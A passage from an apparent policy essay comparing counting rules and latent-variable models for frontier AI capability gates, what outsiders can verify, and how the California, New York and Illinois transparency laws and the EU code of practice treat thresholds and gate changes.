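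A model's flag count does not change when other models improve, but it can become uninformative. Once every new model raises three flags, a gate with k = 3 holds every new model. The developer then has to use harder tests or raise the cutoffs, and only harder tests keep the gate sensitive to the same level of ability.

### What outsiders can check

To check a count, an outsider needs the scores, the cutoffs, the list of pathways and each k, and the arithmetic takes minutes. *RAIL* (2026), which rates an AI product's readiness for use from 1 to 9, is a good example of a rule that is easy to check. Its final rating is the lowest of several limits, and the output records which limits were binding and quotes the evidence for each. Persuasive writing can't affect that calculation, although it might affect the judgements that go into it.

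If the developer publishes fixed weights, a latent-variable model's result can be nearly as easy to check as a counting rule's, because anyone can add up the weighted flags and convert the sum into a probability. Checking where the weights came from is much harder. An outsider would need the full table of past results, the code, the priors and the assumed correlations, and might still prefer a different model that fits equally well.

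*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes feeding evaluation results into Bayesian networks so that developers can make precise and independently verifiable statements about risk. Others could verify that a stated probability follows from a published network, but they could still dispute the probabilities that experts put into the network.

Neither method protects against bad inputs. An outsider who recalculates a count can't tell whether the developer failed to elicit the model's full ability or left out a test that gave an unfavorable result. Transcripts help with the first problem, and a list of tests that the developer publishes before running them helps with the second.

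### What the laws require

Three American states have passed similar transparency laws for frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is already in force and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess capability thresholds, and how they review the results when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments and their results.

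New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe the same matters "in detail". A developer that breaks its own framework can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A state office can also add reporting requirements.

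Illinois goes further than the other two laws by requiring annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts both the framework and audit requirements in 2028. Summaries of results must be machine-readable, which would make it easier to recalculate a gate's result if they included the individual scores.

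The European Union's code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. That chapter, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has the most specific requirements of the four.

| | Thresholds | Release decision | Evidence that others receive |
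|---|---|---|---|
| California | Describe how the developer sets and assesses them | Describe how it reviews the assessments | Public summaries of results |
| New York | The same, in detail | The same, in detail | Public summaries, and more if the state office requires it |
| Illinois | As in California | As in California | Machine-readable public summaries and a redacted audit report |
| EU code | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with a safety margin | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and explain how the decision was made | All relevant results and at least five random samples from each evaluation, for the EU's AI Office |

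None of the four requires a count, a latent-variable model or any other formula. The code comes closest, since its tiers must be measurable and its safety margin must allow for problems such as weak elicitation. A developer could meet the margin requirement by lowering k or by giving a written argument. The public sees less than the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks and model reports "as necessary".

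The rules on changing a gate are also loose. The code lets companies update their frameworks as long as they record how and why. In the three states, a developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. Under these rules, a company could apparently raise k on the day of a release and announce it a month later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore seems to go too far when it says that tiers set in advance stop providers, who choose how much risk to accept, from adjusting that choice just before a release.

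The Illinois audit could make a written rule matter more. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and must explain any material deviations. The auditor does not have to judge whether the thresholds are sensible. If the framework sets a rule that two flags out of three complete a step, the auditor can check whether the developer held every model that completed a pathway. If it only requires staff to weigh all the evidence, the auditor can confirm little more than that they met and wrote down their reasons.
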